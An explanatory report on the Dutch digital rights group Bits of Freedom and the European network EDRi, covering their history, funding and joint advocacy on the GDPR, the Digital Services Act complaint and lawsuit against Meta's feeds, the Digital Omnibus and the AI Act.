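# Bits of Freedom, European Digital Rights (EDRi) and their coalitions on EU technology law

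## What are Bits of Freedom and EDRi, and how are they tied together?

Bits of Freedom is a Dutch organisation that campaigns for digital rights, which are fundamental rights such as privacy and free expression applied to digital technology. It is based in Amsterdam and has the equivalent of about twelve full-time staff. In 2002 it helped to found European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network with an office in Brussels that now has more than 60 member organisations. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, and Amnesty International's technology programme are also members. Most of the written record of Bits of Freedom's and EDRi's work comes from the organisations themselves or from foundations that fund them, so any success they claim needs a second source.

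Much of their joint work concerns three EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets out when companies and public bodies may use personal data and gives people rights over data about them. The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, sets the duties of online platforms, such as dealing with illegal content. The AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of artificial intelligence and sets duties for others considered high-risk.

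### How outsiders can influence an EU law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a law, usually after a public consultation. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the 27 member states sit, each work out their own changes. Negotiators from all three then agree on a common text in closed talks called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council vote on the result. In the Council, most laws need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population, so a blocking minority of at least four states with over 35% of the population can stop one. Outsiders can respond to the consultation and meet the officials drafting the law. In Parliament, they can offer draft amendments to the members responsible for the proposal. The Council is harder to reach from Brussels because each government settles its position at home, where a national organisation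 may have better contacts than any Brussels office. During trilogues, outsiders have to rely on leaked drafts, open letters and whichever negotiators will talk to them. Once the law is in force, they can still influence how it is applied through complaints to regulators and lawsuits.

### Founding, closure and restart

Bits of Freedom gives its founding year as 1999 in its *Annual report 2025*, although Maurice Wessling, an early director, put it in 2000. Within a year or two, Wessling was talking to similar groups abroad. The Finnish delegate Mikko Välimäki (2002), whose notes in *European Digital Rights founding meeting* are the fullest account of those talks, traced them to a first meeting in spring 2001. A mailing list followed that summer, then a meeting at a hacker congress in Berlin. In Amsterdam in January 2002, the groups agreed on EDRi's basic design, an association of national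 organisations under Belgian law with a Brussels office to deal efficiently with the EU.

Ten organisations from seven countries signed EDRi's statutes in Berlin on 8 June 2002, after their delegates had argued for four hours. Two each came from Germany, Austria and the United Kingdom, and one each from the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland and France. Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, objected strongly to a draft aim of promoting "fair use of intellectual property", and the meeting replaced it with "access to information". The next day the delegates elected a temporary board, with Wessling as president and Müller-Maguhn and Meryem Marzouki of the French group IRIS as members. The three had to file the founding papers, work out internal rules and start setting up the Brussels office before a first general assembly in early 2003.

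In EDRi's founding press release, *European Digital Rights launches* (2002), the founders argued that a European body was needed because more and more regulation of the internet, privacy and interception came from the EU, and the pace had quickened since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their concerns included compulsory retention of telecoms data, wiretapping, the cybercrime treaty and the filtering of internet content. The Register's *European Digital Rights launches* (2002) repeated this reasoning in nearly the same words, so it adds little independent confirmation.

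Bits of Freedom's staff did much of EDRi's early work. Wessling (2003) sent out the first issue of *EDRI-gram*, the network's fortnightly newsletter, and EDRi credits Wessling's colleague Sjoera Nas with founding it and editing it until 2005. The newsletter ran on very little money. In January 2006 EDRi announced that it would continue for another year, thanks to about €2,000 in pledges, €1,500 from the Open Society Institute and €4,000 that EDRi had raised itself.

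That same year Bits of Freedom shut its office. Wessling's notice, EDRi's *End of activities Bits of Freedom* (2006), first explains that the only two employees, Wessling and Nas, had both decided to leave. The organisation also had no financial reserve and found it harder each year to draw up a workable budget. *Bits of Freedom*, a note by its funder NLnet, also cites a lack of both people and money, though accounts of the closure often mention only money. The board kept the foundation as a legal entity so that it could continue to present the Big Brother Awards, an annual prize for those who have done most harm to privacy.

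Bits of Freedom seems to have formally remained an EDRi member while it was dormant. *Winner Dutch Big Brother Awards 2007*, which the legal researcher Joris van Hoboken wrote for EDRi's newsletter, carried the byline "EDRI-member Bits of Freedom", as did his *Key privacy concerns in Netherlands 2007* early the next year. The two bylines are weak evidence that the foundation was still active. In October 2008, EDRi's general assembly admitted another Dutch member, Vrijschrift, a foundation for free software and open knowledge, which brought the membership to 29 (EDRi, 2008).

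Bits of Freedom restarted in August 2009 with a grant from the Dutch foundation Internet4All, which was enough for three years according to 24oranges' *Digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom restarted* (2009). The new director, Ot van Daalen, announced the return in EDRi's newsletter. In *ENDitorial* (2009), he promised to influence policy at European as well as national level and called cooperation between digital rights organisations essential to that. Van Hoboken joined the new board.

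### How the network works now

Organisations can take part in EDRi as members, affiliates or observers. According to EDRi's *Our Network*, a member must be a non-profit, non-governmental organisation that works independently of commercial, industrial and political interests. Members have an equal voice in EDRi's political positions, vote at its General Assembly and may nominate candidates for its board. In return they pay an annual fee, support joint campaigns as far as they can, and tell the Brussels office when they lobby at EU level.

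Affiliates join strategic discussions and receive the monitoring of EU policy by EDRi's office, and EDRi normally expects them to become full members within two years. Observer status is open to individuals, to organisations that do not meet the formal requirements, and to organisations that meet them but differ considerably from EDRi in method or mission. Observers may join the discussion of EDRi's positions but have no vote.

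EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 47 members, 12 affiliates and 9 observer organisations at the end of 2025. Bits of Freedom, a national group, and Access Now, an international one, are both members and have the same formal say. Amnesty is an observer, so it can take part in EDRi's debates but cannot vote. Vrijschrift, also Dutch, is a full member, as is Open Future, which EDRi lists both under the Netherlands and among its Europe-wide organisations.

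EDRi's General Assembly meets once a year. It met in Paris in May 2025 with 85 participants, re-elected two board members and adopted a strategy for 2025–2030. The assembly also chose the current executive director, Amber Sinha. None of the six board members listed in April 2026 comes from Bits of Freedom. One, Karolina Iwańska, works for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, another EDRi member with a base in the Netherlands. The Brussels office had 20 staff that month, seven of them in policy posts.

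Much of the daily work happens in working groups, where the office and interested members develop a position on one topic. In June 2025, for example, EDRi and nine organisations, including Bits of Freedom, Access Now and Vrijschrift, published a paper calling for an EU-wide ban on spyware. A similar body, the AI core group, steered the network's work on the AI Act.

The 2025–2030 strategy, on which three-quarters of members and affiliates commented, also describes who leads on what. In some key areas, the Brussels office leads coordination and advocacy at EU level, while members contribute and pursue their own priorities at home. Members lead on a few subjects, such as militarisation, and on tactics such as litigation and national campaigns. Bits of Freedom's 2025 lawsuit against Meta under the DSA fits this division of work.

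Members get mostly access and information from EDRi. Dimitar Zagorski of Wikimedia Europe told the MacArthur Foundation that joining forces with EDRi sometimes produces meetings "that individually wouldn't be possible". The foundation was profiling a grantee to which it has given $1.02 million since 2022, so this is friendly testimony, but the claim is modest and specific enough to be believable.

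Bits of Freedom holds one formal post in EDRi beyond its membership. In 2025 EDRi began a pilot scheme to pass money on to its members and close partners, and gave Bits of Freedom a seat on the five-person committee behind it, alongside Wikimedia, ARTICLE 19, an EDRi manager and an outside expert on philanthropy. The committee designed two calls for proposals. One offered grants of €6,000 to €10,000 for organisational needs, and six of the 14 applications succeeded. Under the other, eight members shared more than €100,000 for work on platform accountability. Bits of Freedom was not among the recipients that year, although its *Supporters & finances* for 2024 lists support from EDRi for its work on platforms. The seat gives Bits of Freedom some say over money inside the network. On policy, it has the same vote as every other member, plus any influence its staff can earn in the working groups.

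Informal ties run deeper than the organisation chart. Wessling, Nas, van Daalen and van Hoboken all appear among EDRi's individual observers.

### Money and independence

Bits of Freedom is a small organisation and one of EDRi's 47 members, but its 2025 income was nearly three-quarters of EDRi's, according to Bits of Freedom's audited annual accounts, *Jaarrekening 2025*.

| 2025 | EDRi | Bits of Freedom |
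|---|---|---|
| Total income | €2,467,057 | €1,819,385 |
| Foundations and other non-profits | €1,779,353 (72%) | €1,081,410 (59%) |
| Separate project funding | – | €149,974 (8%) |
| Individuals | €47,445 (2%) | €473,721 (26%) |
| Companies | €416,869 (17%) | €57,167 (3%) |
| Member and observer fees | €121,124 (5%) | – |
| Other | €102,266 (4%) | €57,113 (3%) |
| Total spending | €2,387,627 | €1,911,714 |

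Bits of Freedom budgeted an income of about €2.59 million for 2026, more than EDRi received in 2025. It spent slightly more than it earned in 2025 but ended the year with reserves of about €1.4 million, up from none in 2006. Much of the difference between the two organisations' finances comes from individual supporters. Bits of Freedom's *Supporters & finances* for 2025 reports 3,591 regular donors. EDRi, which has no national public of its own, raised only a tenth as much from individuals as Bits of Freedom did.

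Many of the same foundations also fund both organisations. Bits of Freedom names Adessium, Limelight, Democracy and Media, Goeie Grutten and Civitates among its funders. All five gave to EDRi in 2025, providing a total of €370,402, or 15% of EDRi's income. Luminate and the Open Society Foundations supported Bits of Freedom in 2024 and EDRi in 2025. The Ford Foundation, one of EDRi's larger donors, gave Bits of Freedom $50,000 in 2019 for research and campaigning "before European authorities".

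Donors could compromise both organisations' independence. A foundation can influence their work without dictating positions, by funding one topic and not another. Company money raises a more direct concern. Vodafone Germany's €250,000 made up a tenth of EDRi's income in 2025, and telecoms operators have an interest in EU rules on data retention, one of EDRi's subjects. DuckDuckGo, which gave EDRi €42,838, runs a search engine that competes with Google. EDRi campaigned for the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on the market power of large platforms, to curb self-preferencing, where a company such as Google favours its own products over those of rivals. None of this shows that a donor changed either organisation's position, and companies may well pay for campaigns they already agree with.

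Bits of Freedom refuses money from governments and Big Tech to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. Companies together may supply at most a third of its income, and no single company may give more than a tenth of its continuity reserve, a limit of about €61,000 at the end of 2025. Vodafone's gift to EDRi was four times that limit. Bits of Freedom also prefers many small company supporters to a few large ones, so that either side can end the support without harming the organisation's work.

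EDRi relies more on disclosure and on a spread of donors. It publishes how much each company and foundation gives, which lets outsiders look for conflicts of interest but does not limit how much any one donor can contribute. At the end of 2025, its operating reserve was large enough for 4.3 months. EDRi is also less strict about public money. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU body, gave it €14,000 in 2025, and an older members' page, EDRi (2010), acknowledges support from an EU funding programme.

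Bits of Freedom's rules keep out money from governments and Big Tech, but its dependence on foundations is growing. It wants at least a third of its income to come from individuals, though their share was 26% in 2025 and it expects 18% in five years' time. It hopes to get 72% from foundations by 2028, the same share as EDRi gets now.

The grants that EDRi passed on in 2025 show foundations' influence, at least over topics. Stiftung Mercator and Civitates paid for the platform grants, and the Open Society Justice Initiative paid for a third set, on secure communications. Only the small grants for members' own organisational needs came from money EDRi could spend as it chose. Bits of Freedom says project funding is less than ideal because it puts effectiveness, good employment practices and the retention of expertise at risk.

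## What have they done together on the GDPR and the Digital Services Act?

### The making of the GDPR

The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in April 2016. EDRi's *Our victories timeline* credits the network's work between 2011 and 2013 with improving several important parts of the proposal in Parliament's Civil Liberties Committee. This claim concerns Parliament's negotiating position rather than the final law, since the committee voted in October 2013 and agreement with the governments took another two years. Members of Parliament had also tabled almost 4,000 amendments, some copied from lobbyists' papers, so it is hard to trace any change to a single organisation.

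EDRi also says that it "greatly influenced" Articles 11, 23 and 32, but it isn't certain which articles these are, because the numbering later changed. In the Commission's draft, they covered clear information for the public, data protection by design (building privacy into a product from the start) and telling people when their data has leaked. In the final GDPR, they cover processing that doesn't require identifying anyone, the limits governments may place on people's rights, and security. EDRi seems more likely to mean the draft articles, since the entry appears among events of 2015, when the old numbering was still in use. All three duties in those draft articles ended up in the law, but the Commission had put them in its first proposal, so EDRi can at most have improved or defended them.

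EDRi's broader claim is that it played a key role in civil society's efforts, which is easier to accept. None of its entries on the making of the law mentions Bits of Freedom.

The network had another chance in 2025, when the EU adopted a regulation on how national authorities handle cross-border GDPR complaints. EDRi had followed the proposal for several years and held a roundtable on it with BEUC, the European consumer organisation. EDRi said the final text included some of its key demands but fell short overall. This is probably close to the truth, since a campaigning organisation has little reason to understate its success.

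### My Data Done Right

Bits of Freedom's own contribution is easier to see after the GDPR began to apply. In 2018 it launched My Data Done Right, an online tool that wrote people's data requests for them. The law lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them, and have that data corrected, deleted or moved elsewhere, but many people don't know where to send such a request or how to word it.

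According to EDRi, Bits of Freedom formed a European coalition of organisations around the tool to help residents use their rights. The idea came from a national member and the network helped spread it, whereas the Brussels office had led the work on the text of the law. EDRi doesn't name the coalition's members or say how many people sent a request, so the tool is better evidence of cooperation than of any effect on companies.

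### From writing the DSA to enforcing it

EDRi started work on the DSA before the Commission proposed it. In 2020 Parliament adopted three reports on what the law should contain. EDRi claims credit for the reports' strong focus on fundamental rights and for their requests for rules on content moderation, rights to interoperability (letting users of one service communicate with those of another) and bodies to enforce the law. The final DSA regulates content moderation and sets up a system of enforcement, while interoperability went into the Digital Markets Act in a narrower form. Parliament's reports were not binding on the Commission, which had its own reasons to regulate moderation, so the overlap between the reports and the DSA is only weak evidence of EDRi's influence.

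Since the law took effect, the network has put much of its effort into complaints. In an EDRi working group, more than a dozen members and partners compare experiences and prepare joint cases. Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American EDRi member, lead the separate DSA Human Rights Alliance, which coordinates organisations' work on enforcement and fundamental rights.

Some of these complaints target X, formerly Twitter. In July 2025 Bits of Freedom, EDRi and seven other organisations accused it of using sensitive personal data to target advertisements (EDRi, *CSOs file DSA complaint against X over targeted ads using sensitive data*, 2025). The complaint was based on research into X's advertising archive by AI Forensics, one of the nine. EDRi and its Romanian member ApTI had more success with another complaint, about the forms that approved organisations, known as trusted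 flaggers, use to report illegal content. Every non-English version they tested led to a form that didn't work. EDRi says that X then brought the process into line with the DSA.

### The complaint about Meta's feeds

The network's best-documented DSA case concerns the order in which Facebook and Instagram show posts. Both normally use a recommender system, an algorithm that picks and ranks posts, and base it on profiling, meaning on what they have learned about each user's behaviour. Three articles of the DSA bear on this:

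- Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender system that does not use profiling.
- Article 27(3) requires a "directly and easily accessible" way to choose between the available systems and to change that choice at any time.
- Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their free choice, often called dark patterns.

Bits of Freedom and EDRi filed their complaint in April 2025 together with Convocation Research + Design and Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a German EDRi member that defends civil liberties in court. They acted for an Irish user of both platforms, under a DSA provision that lets people authorise organisations to complain for them. The complaint went to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, because Meta has its European headquarters in Ireland.

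Bits of Freedom, Convocation Research + Design, EDRi and GFF's *Complaint against Meta Platforms* (2025) draws on checks of the two platforms in February 2024, July 2024 and March 2025. Meta had introduced a chronological feed of posts from accounts a user follows, apparently to comply with Article 38. This feed took more steps to reach than the profiled feed, and users could not make it their default, so they had to choose it again on each visit. Between the second and third checks, the only change the organisations found was that Facebook had moved a box labelled "Feeds" from the bottom of a menu to the top.

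The organisations acknowledged a gap in their argument, since the DSA does not explicitly say that users must be able to set the feed without profiling as their default. They derived this requirement from the purpose of Article 27(3) and the ban on manipulative design, reasoning that users hardly have a choice if their selection disappears whenever they close the app. Meta also had a motive to make switching awkward, because people stay on the platform longer with a profiled feed and so see more advertisements.

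### Bits of Freedom goes to court

The Irish regulator was still assessing the complaint when the Dutch government fell and elections were called for 29 October 2025. Bits of Freedom writes in *Our highlights* that it could no longer wait. It argued that voters should be able to decide what information they see, especially during a campaign. In September it started summary proceedings in Amsterdam, a fast procedure in which a judge can impose provisional measures before any full trial.

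Bits of Freedom was the only claimant in the case and carried the legal and financial risk. Bits of Freedom (2025) listed Amnesty International, ARTICLE 19, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, AI Forensics, EU Disinfo Lab and the Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond among the supporters, whose backing gave the case more public weight.

On 2 October the court found that Meta was violating Articles 27(3) and 38. In *Ineffective by design*, an analysis for the DSA Observatory, Fabbri (2026) explains how the judge filled the gap in the law's wording. The judge reasoned that selecting the feed without profiling takes a deliberate action, so moving to another part of the app can't reasonably count as a decision to undo it. Having to choose repeatedly tires users into giving up, which the judge considered contrary to Article 25 as well.

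The court gave Meta two weeks to make two changes for Dutch users. Facebook and Instagram had to keep a user's choice of feed, even after the user visited another section or closed the app. Meta also had to make the option easy to reach on Facebook's homepage, in the short-video section Reels on both platforms, and on Instagram's homepage in the Android app. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. The judge did not order Meta to make the chronological feed the default, so users who don't choose a feed still get the profiled one.

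Meta replied that the matter belonged to the Commission and European regulators, not to national courts. It also argued that any measures should end with the election, and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri considers the last two arguments inconsistent and takes them as a sign that Meta did not intend to comply. That goes too far, because a company can argue both that a case stops being urgent after an election and that two weeks is too short to rebuild an app.

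On 28 October, the day before the election, the appeal judges gave Meta more time by suspending the order until the end of the year. Bits of Freedom had won, but too late for the election that had prompted it to sue.

Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, though it said about 4% of users would not see them until mid-March because of technical problems. It had also appealed. One working day before the hearing on 26 January, according to Bits of Freedom (2026), Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA. That left mainly urgency and the size of the penalty in dispute.

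On 10 March 2026, in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the case had remained urgent after the election because it concerned people's freedom to gather information. The court doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million because of Meta's finances and how quickly Meta would have reached the old limit. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. It also lost on a smaller point, since the court thought Instagram users would understand that a small downward arrow opens a menu with other feeds.

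Bits of Freedom and its partners have made this ruling sound stronger than it is. In EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026), the four complainants write that the appeal court confirmed Meta's "continuing unlawful conduct" in violation of the DSA. In the English translation on Bits of Freedom's website, the judges refer to "(alleged) ongoing unlawful conduct". The judges did not need to decide whether Meta broke the law, because Meta had dropped that part of its appeal. Bits of Freedom also said that the judges had upheld the original two-week deadline, but the judges wrote that the earlier suspension had implicitly acknowledged that two weeks was unrealistic, and they saw no reason to rule on it again. The first court's finding still stands, but it is provisional, and Meta has announced full proceedings to contest it.

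Meta has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Fabbri expects that a win for Bits of Freedom could set an important precedent elsewhere in the EU, while a win for Meta could bring back the old feeds.

Meanwhile, Bits of Freedom had to check whether Meta was obeying. Its *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes months of testing the apps with help from users, lawyers, technical experts and other organisations. Meta introduced the changes in stages and showed different versions to different groups, so a tester who saw an old screen could not tell whether it was a bug, an experiment or a breach of the order. By late August, Bits of Freedom concluded that Meta seemed to be complying with every order. The two sides were still discussing whether it had done so on time, which matters because of the daily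 penalties.

This is a real change to two very large platforms, and the court record supports that without relying on Bits of Freedom's publicity. How much it changes what people see depends on how many switch.

### Back to Ireland

Meta changed its apps only for users in the Netherlands, so the complaint in Ireland matters more for the rest of the EU. On 5 May 2026, almost 13 months after receiving the complaint, the Irish regulator opened formal investigations into Facebook and Instagram, one for each platform. They concern Articles 27(3) and 25(1) but not Article 38, because only the Commission can enforce the DSA's additional duties for very large platforms. A breach could cost Meta up to 6% of its turnover, far more than the Dutch penalty. Meta told the Irish Examiner that it disagreed with any suggestion that it had breached the DSA.

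The complainants quickly claimed some of the credit, responding to the regulator's mention of "an assessment of complaints" with "That would be us." Coimisiún na Meán's *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) doesn't name any complainant, and also cites reviews by the regulator's own staff and cooperation with the Commission and other national regulators. The complaint very likely contributed, but nothing public shows that either it or the Dutch rulings were decisive. The organisations also complained that the regulator had told them little during the process.

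EDRi's accounts differ on who did what. Its full annual report correctly says that Bits of Freedom secured the Dutch ruling, but a summary of that report counts the ruling among EDRi's own legal actions, achieved "with our member Bits of Freedom" (EDRi, 2026). The full report also credits EDRi and GFF with the challenge to Meta's profiling, without mentioning that Bits of Freedom filed that complaint too. The case documents show that all four organisations brought the Irish complaint and that Bits of Freedom alone brought the lawsuit. But the lawsuit relied on the same three articles and much the same argument as the complaint, so the partners had probably helped to build the case that Bits of Freedom took to court.

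### Defending the GDPR against the Digital Omnibus

While the Meta case was in court, the Commission was preparing to amend some of the laws the network had worked on. On 19 November 2025 it published the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws, including delays to parts of the AI Act.

The Commission and business groups argue that overlapping rules waste companies' time and make Europe less competitive. The Commission expects the package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Some of the changes are hard to object to. For example, a company that suffers a cyberattack may now have to report it to several authorities under different laws, and the Omnibus would let it make all those reports in one place.

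The changes to what the GDPR protects are more contentious. One would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information counts as personal only for an organisation with reasonable means to identify the person. The Commission says this follows a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on data with names removed. Critics worry that companies that track people without knowing their names could decide for themselves that the GDPR doesn't apply to them.

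The Omnibus would also confirm that developing and running AI systems can qualify as a "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets organisations use personal data without consent when their interest outweighs the person's. Companies would gain certainty about training AI on personal data, but people would have to object afterwards instead of agreeing beforehand.

Organisations could also refuse requests for access to data, or charge for them, if they believe the requester is abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. Companies receive some requests that are a tactic in another dispute. But employees and journalists also use access requests to uncover wrongdoing, and companies could more easily refuse their requests too. The right of access is one of the rights that My Data Done Right was meant to make easier to use.

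EDRi opposed the plans well before they were published. At a Commission meeting on the GDPR in the summer of 2025, it argued against reopening the law. It also helped lead a much broader coalition with trade unions and environmental groups. In this coalition, 470 organisations signed a joint letter against cuts to social, environmental and digital protections. In October EDRi hosted a two-day meeting of the coalition in Brussels. Bits of Freedom took part and recalls that about a hundred other organisations attended, while EDRi counts just over a hundred people.

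When a draft of the Omnibus leaked, EDRi got more than 130 organisations to sign a letter urging the Commission not to reopen the core protections of the GDPR, the AI Act and the ePrivacy rules on the confidentiality of communications. On the day the Commission published the Omnibus, EDRi and the campaign groups Avaaz, WeMove and People vs Big Tech put up posters around the EU quarter and parked billboard trucks in front of the Commission. They called on its president, Ursula von der Leyen, to stand up to Trump-backed tech billionaires.

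The immediate effect was small. EDRi itself found only minor improvements between the leaked draft and the published package. The campaign may have done more to prepare for the next stage, in Parliament and the Council.

Bits of Freedom's role here is less clear than in the Meta case. It reports sending letters urging the Commission to protect digital rights but doesn't specify which letters, so it is unclear whether it signed the one from the 130 organisations. EDRi does not name Bits of Freedom among the partners in the poster campaign.

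## How did the coalition try to shape the AI Act, and what did it get?

Bits of Freedom, EDRi, Access Now and Amnesty left their clearest joint record on the AI Act, because their statements list the organisations that wrote them. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 listed the uses it considered high-risk, such as selecting job applicants or assessing benefit claims. It put nearly all the duties on providers, who develop the systems, and few on deployers, the companies and public bodies that use them.

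### A few drafters, many signatures

In November 2021 ten organisations drafted a common list of demands for the AI Act. It had 115 signatories, a number that later grew to 123. Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* names the drafters as EDRi, Access Now, Bits of Freedom, Panoptykon Foundation, epicenter.works, AlgorithmWatch, the European Disability Forum, Fair Trials, PICUM (which works for undocumented migrants) and ANEC (which represents consumers in standard-setting). Half of the ten are neither EDRi nor among its current members. Amnesty signed the list but did not help draft it.

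Much of the statement is close to legal drafting. For example, the coalition wanted the ban on social scoring to cover private companies and to drop the phrase "over a certain period of time". A member of Parliament could turn such a request into an amendment with little extra work.

By July 2023, when trilogues were beginning, the drafting group had grown to thirteen organisations. Eight of the original ten remained, including Bits of Freedom, EDRi and Access Now. The five newcomers were Amnesty International, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), Electronic Frontier Norway, the Hermes Center and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, all of which had signed the first statement. About 150 organisations signed the second statement, Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues*. Amnesty was in the group that wrote the demands, although it has no vote in EDRi.

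The links in the 2023 statement suggest how the drafters divided the work. Access Now hosts the detailed papers on emotion recognition and on biometric categorisation, which sorts people by traits such as ethnicity. Fair Trials hosts the material on predictive policing, AlgorithmWatch hosts the paper on the public register of AI systems, and EDRi hosts the papers on biometric identification and deployers' duties. An organisation may not have written the papers it hosts, but the topics match each one's specialism.

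Besides being a signatory, Bits of Freedom is named in EDRi (2022) as one of nine organisations behind a set of proposed amendments on deployers' duties. The amendments would have required deployers to check how a system might affect people's rights before using it. This demand was later more successful than most. The paper credits all nine organisations together, so it is unclear how much of it Bits of Freedom wrote.

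Amnesty contributed its own research, some of it on Dutch algorithms, and particularly emphasised people outside the EU's protection. Amnesty International's *EU: Artificial Intelligence rulebook fails to stop proliferation of abusive technologies* criticises the final law for allowing the continued export of harmful AI and giving migrants weaker safeguards. Amnesty also describes the coalition as led by EDRi, which helps confirm this because Amnesty is a much larger organisation with no need to exaggerate EDRi's role.

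### Five demands and what became of them

Parliament's first draft, from April 2022, disappointed the coalition. In Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft report* (2022), the groups complained that the draft did not improve the Commission's existing bans and added none on migration. In June 2023, Parliament adopted a position much closer to their demands.

The coalition had meanwhile supplied ready-made amendments, so it probably had some influence, but Parliament was already leaning that way. In June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities had called for a ban on recognising people in public spaces. That October, a month before the first joint statement, Parliament had passed a resolution against biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing.

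The table tracks five demands. A demand counts as won or partly won only if the final Act went clearly further than the Commission's proposal, or kept out a change the coalition opposed. Remote biometric identification means recognising people from a distance, for example by running facial recognition on street cameras.

| Demand | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 | Result |
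|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban remote biometric identification in public | Art. 5(1)(d): ban on live use by police, with exceptions | Art. 5: full ban on live use; searches of recorded footage only with a judge's approval, for serious crimes | Art. 5(1)(h): ban on live use by police, with exceptions; Art. 26(10): conditions on searching recorded footage | Lost |
| Ban predictive policing | Annex III: high-risk | Art. 5: ban on predictions based on profiling, location or past offences | Art. 5(1)(d): ban on predicting a person's offending solely from profiling or personality traits | Partly won |
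| Ban emotion recognition | Art. 52: people must be told; Annex III: some police and border uses high-risk | Art. 5: ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Art. 5(1)(f): ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | Partly won |
| Fundamental rights impact assessments by all deployers of high-risk AI | None | Art. 29a: nearly all deployers | Art. 27: public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Partly won |
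| No extra test in Article 6 that lets providers rate their own systems as not high-risk | No such test | Art. 6: test, but the provider must notify a regulator, which can object | Art. 6(3): test that providers apply themselves; they must then register the system | Lost |

How much the coalition won on biometric identification is debatable. The Act contains a ban, and EU governments accepted more safeguards than the Commission had proposed, including an impact assessment before live use. But the ban is much like the one the coalition set out to replace, and it doesn't cover shops or other private users.

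The governments' reasons for accepting live identification appear in the Act's preamble. The use must be strictly necessary for a public interest that outweighs the risks, namely searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an attack or another threat to life, or finding suspects in listed serious crimes. The practical case for police use is that software can search a crowd for one face far faster than officers can. According to Statewatch, interior ministries had favoured going further by letting private companies run such systems for the police.

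The coalition wanted no exceptions, even for finding a missing child, because police can only search this way if the cameras and software are already in place and the system scans everyone who walks past.

The Council also exempted AI used exclusively for national security. It argued that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The coalition asked negotiators to reject this exemption, but they kept it.

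The Act's ban on predictive policing covers only predictions of a person's risk of offending that are based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software to support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime, and forecasts about neighbourhoods generally fall outside the ban. Even so, the Commission's proposal had contained no ban on predictive policing or emotion recognition.

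The impact assessment is the coalition's best result. In AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), the coalition claims to have convinced the EU to include it. That is plausible, since the demand appears in the coalition's 2021 statement but not in the Commission's proposal. Other groups also pressed for it. *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards in the EU AI Act* (2023), by Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and national human rights institutions, warned during the trilogues against weakening Parliament's version. Agence Europe's *AI Act, some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments of AI* reported that more than sixty organisations, including Amnesty, Access Now and EDRi, had written to the negotiators in September.

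Negotiators weakened the assessment requirement anyway. A private employer that uses AI to sort job applications does not normally have to carry out an assessment. Deployers that do have to carry one out must describe the likely harms and what they will do if those harms occur. The coalition had asked that they also be required to consult the people affected, but they are not.

The coalition lost ground on Article 6 during the negotiations. The Commission had treated every use on its list as high-risk. Parliament and the Council thought this too broad, because it would put the full set of duties on minor tools, such as software that sorts incoming documents. The coalition blamed lobbying by large technology companies and warned that providers would underrate their own systems. The final text does not treat every listed use as high-risk, but it includes an important limit, which is that a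 listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

The organisations were unhappy with the outcome. In reactions EDRi collected from the coalition, Access Now called the Act a failure for human rights and Bits of Freedom was sceptical. EDRi's answer to whether the law centred on people and human rights was "Not really", though it saw "some silver linings".

### The guidelines on prohibited AI

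After the vote, the coalition turned to how authorities would apply the law. Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024) wrote a guide to enforcement for campaigners and their funders, *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, and thanked members of the AI coalition that EDRi coordinates. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on their meaning that month.

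EDRi counts those guidelines as a success for its AI core group of 20 active members and some close allies. It writes that the 140-page document took up the group's recommendations "to a large extent" and resolved some of EDRi's main criticisms of the Act, such as the blanket exception for national security.

The first part of this claim is fair on some points. For example, under the guidelines, the ban on emotion recognition at work also protects job applicants. But the guidelines leave most forecasts about places outside the ban on predictive policing.

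The claim about national security is overstated. The guidelines explain that a system loses its exemption if it is also used for ordinary policing, but the Act's preamble had already established that. The exemption remains in Article 2(3), and the guidelines can neither remove it nor bind the courts. An overlap between EDRi's advice and the Commission's text also doesn't show that the advice influenced the text, since companies, governments and academics gave advice too.

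### The Omnibus reopens the Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the Act as part of the Digital Omnibus. The AI changes were handled in a separate law, and in spring 2026, just before the trilogues, 40 organisations, including Bits of Freedom, EDRi, Access Now and Amnesty, asked the negotiators to reject it. They objected in Amnesty International's *Open Letter: Safeguard the AI Act* that the Commission had proposed far more than technical changes without an impact assessment or a proper public consultation.

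The EU still adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, the European Parliament approved it on 16 June, and the Council of the European Union did so on 29 June. The law has been in force since 27 July, according to the law firm Cobalt.

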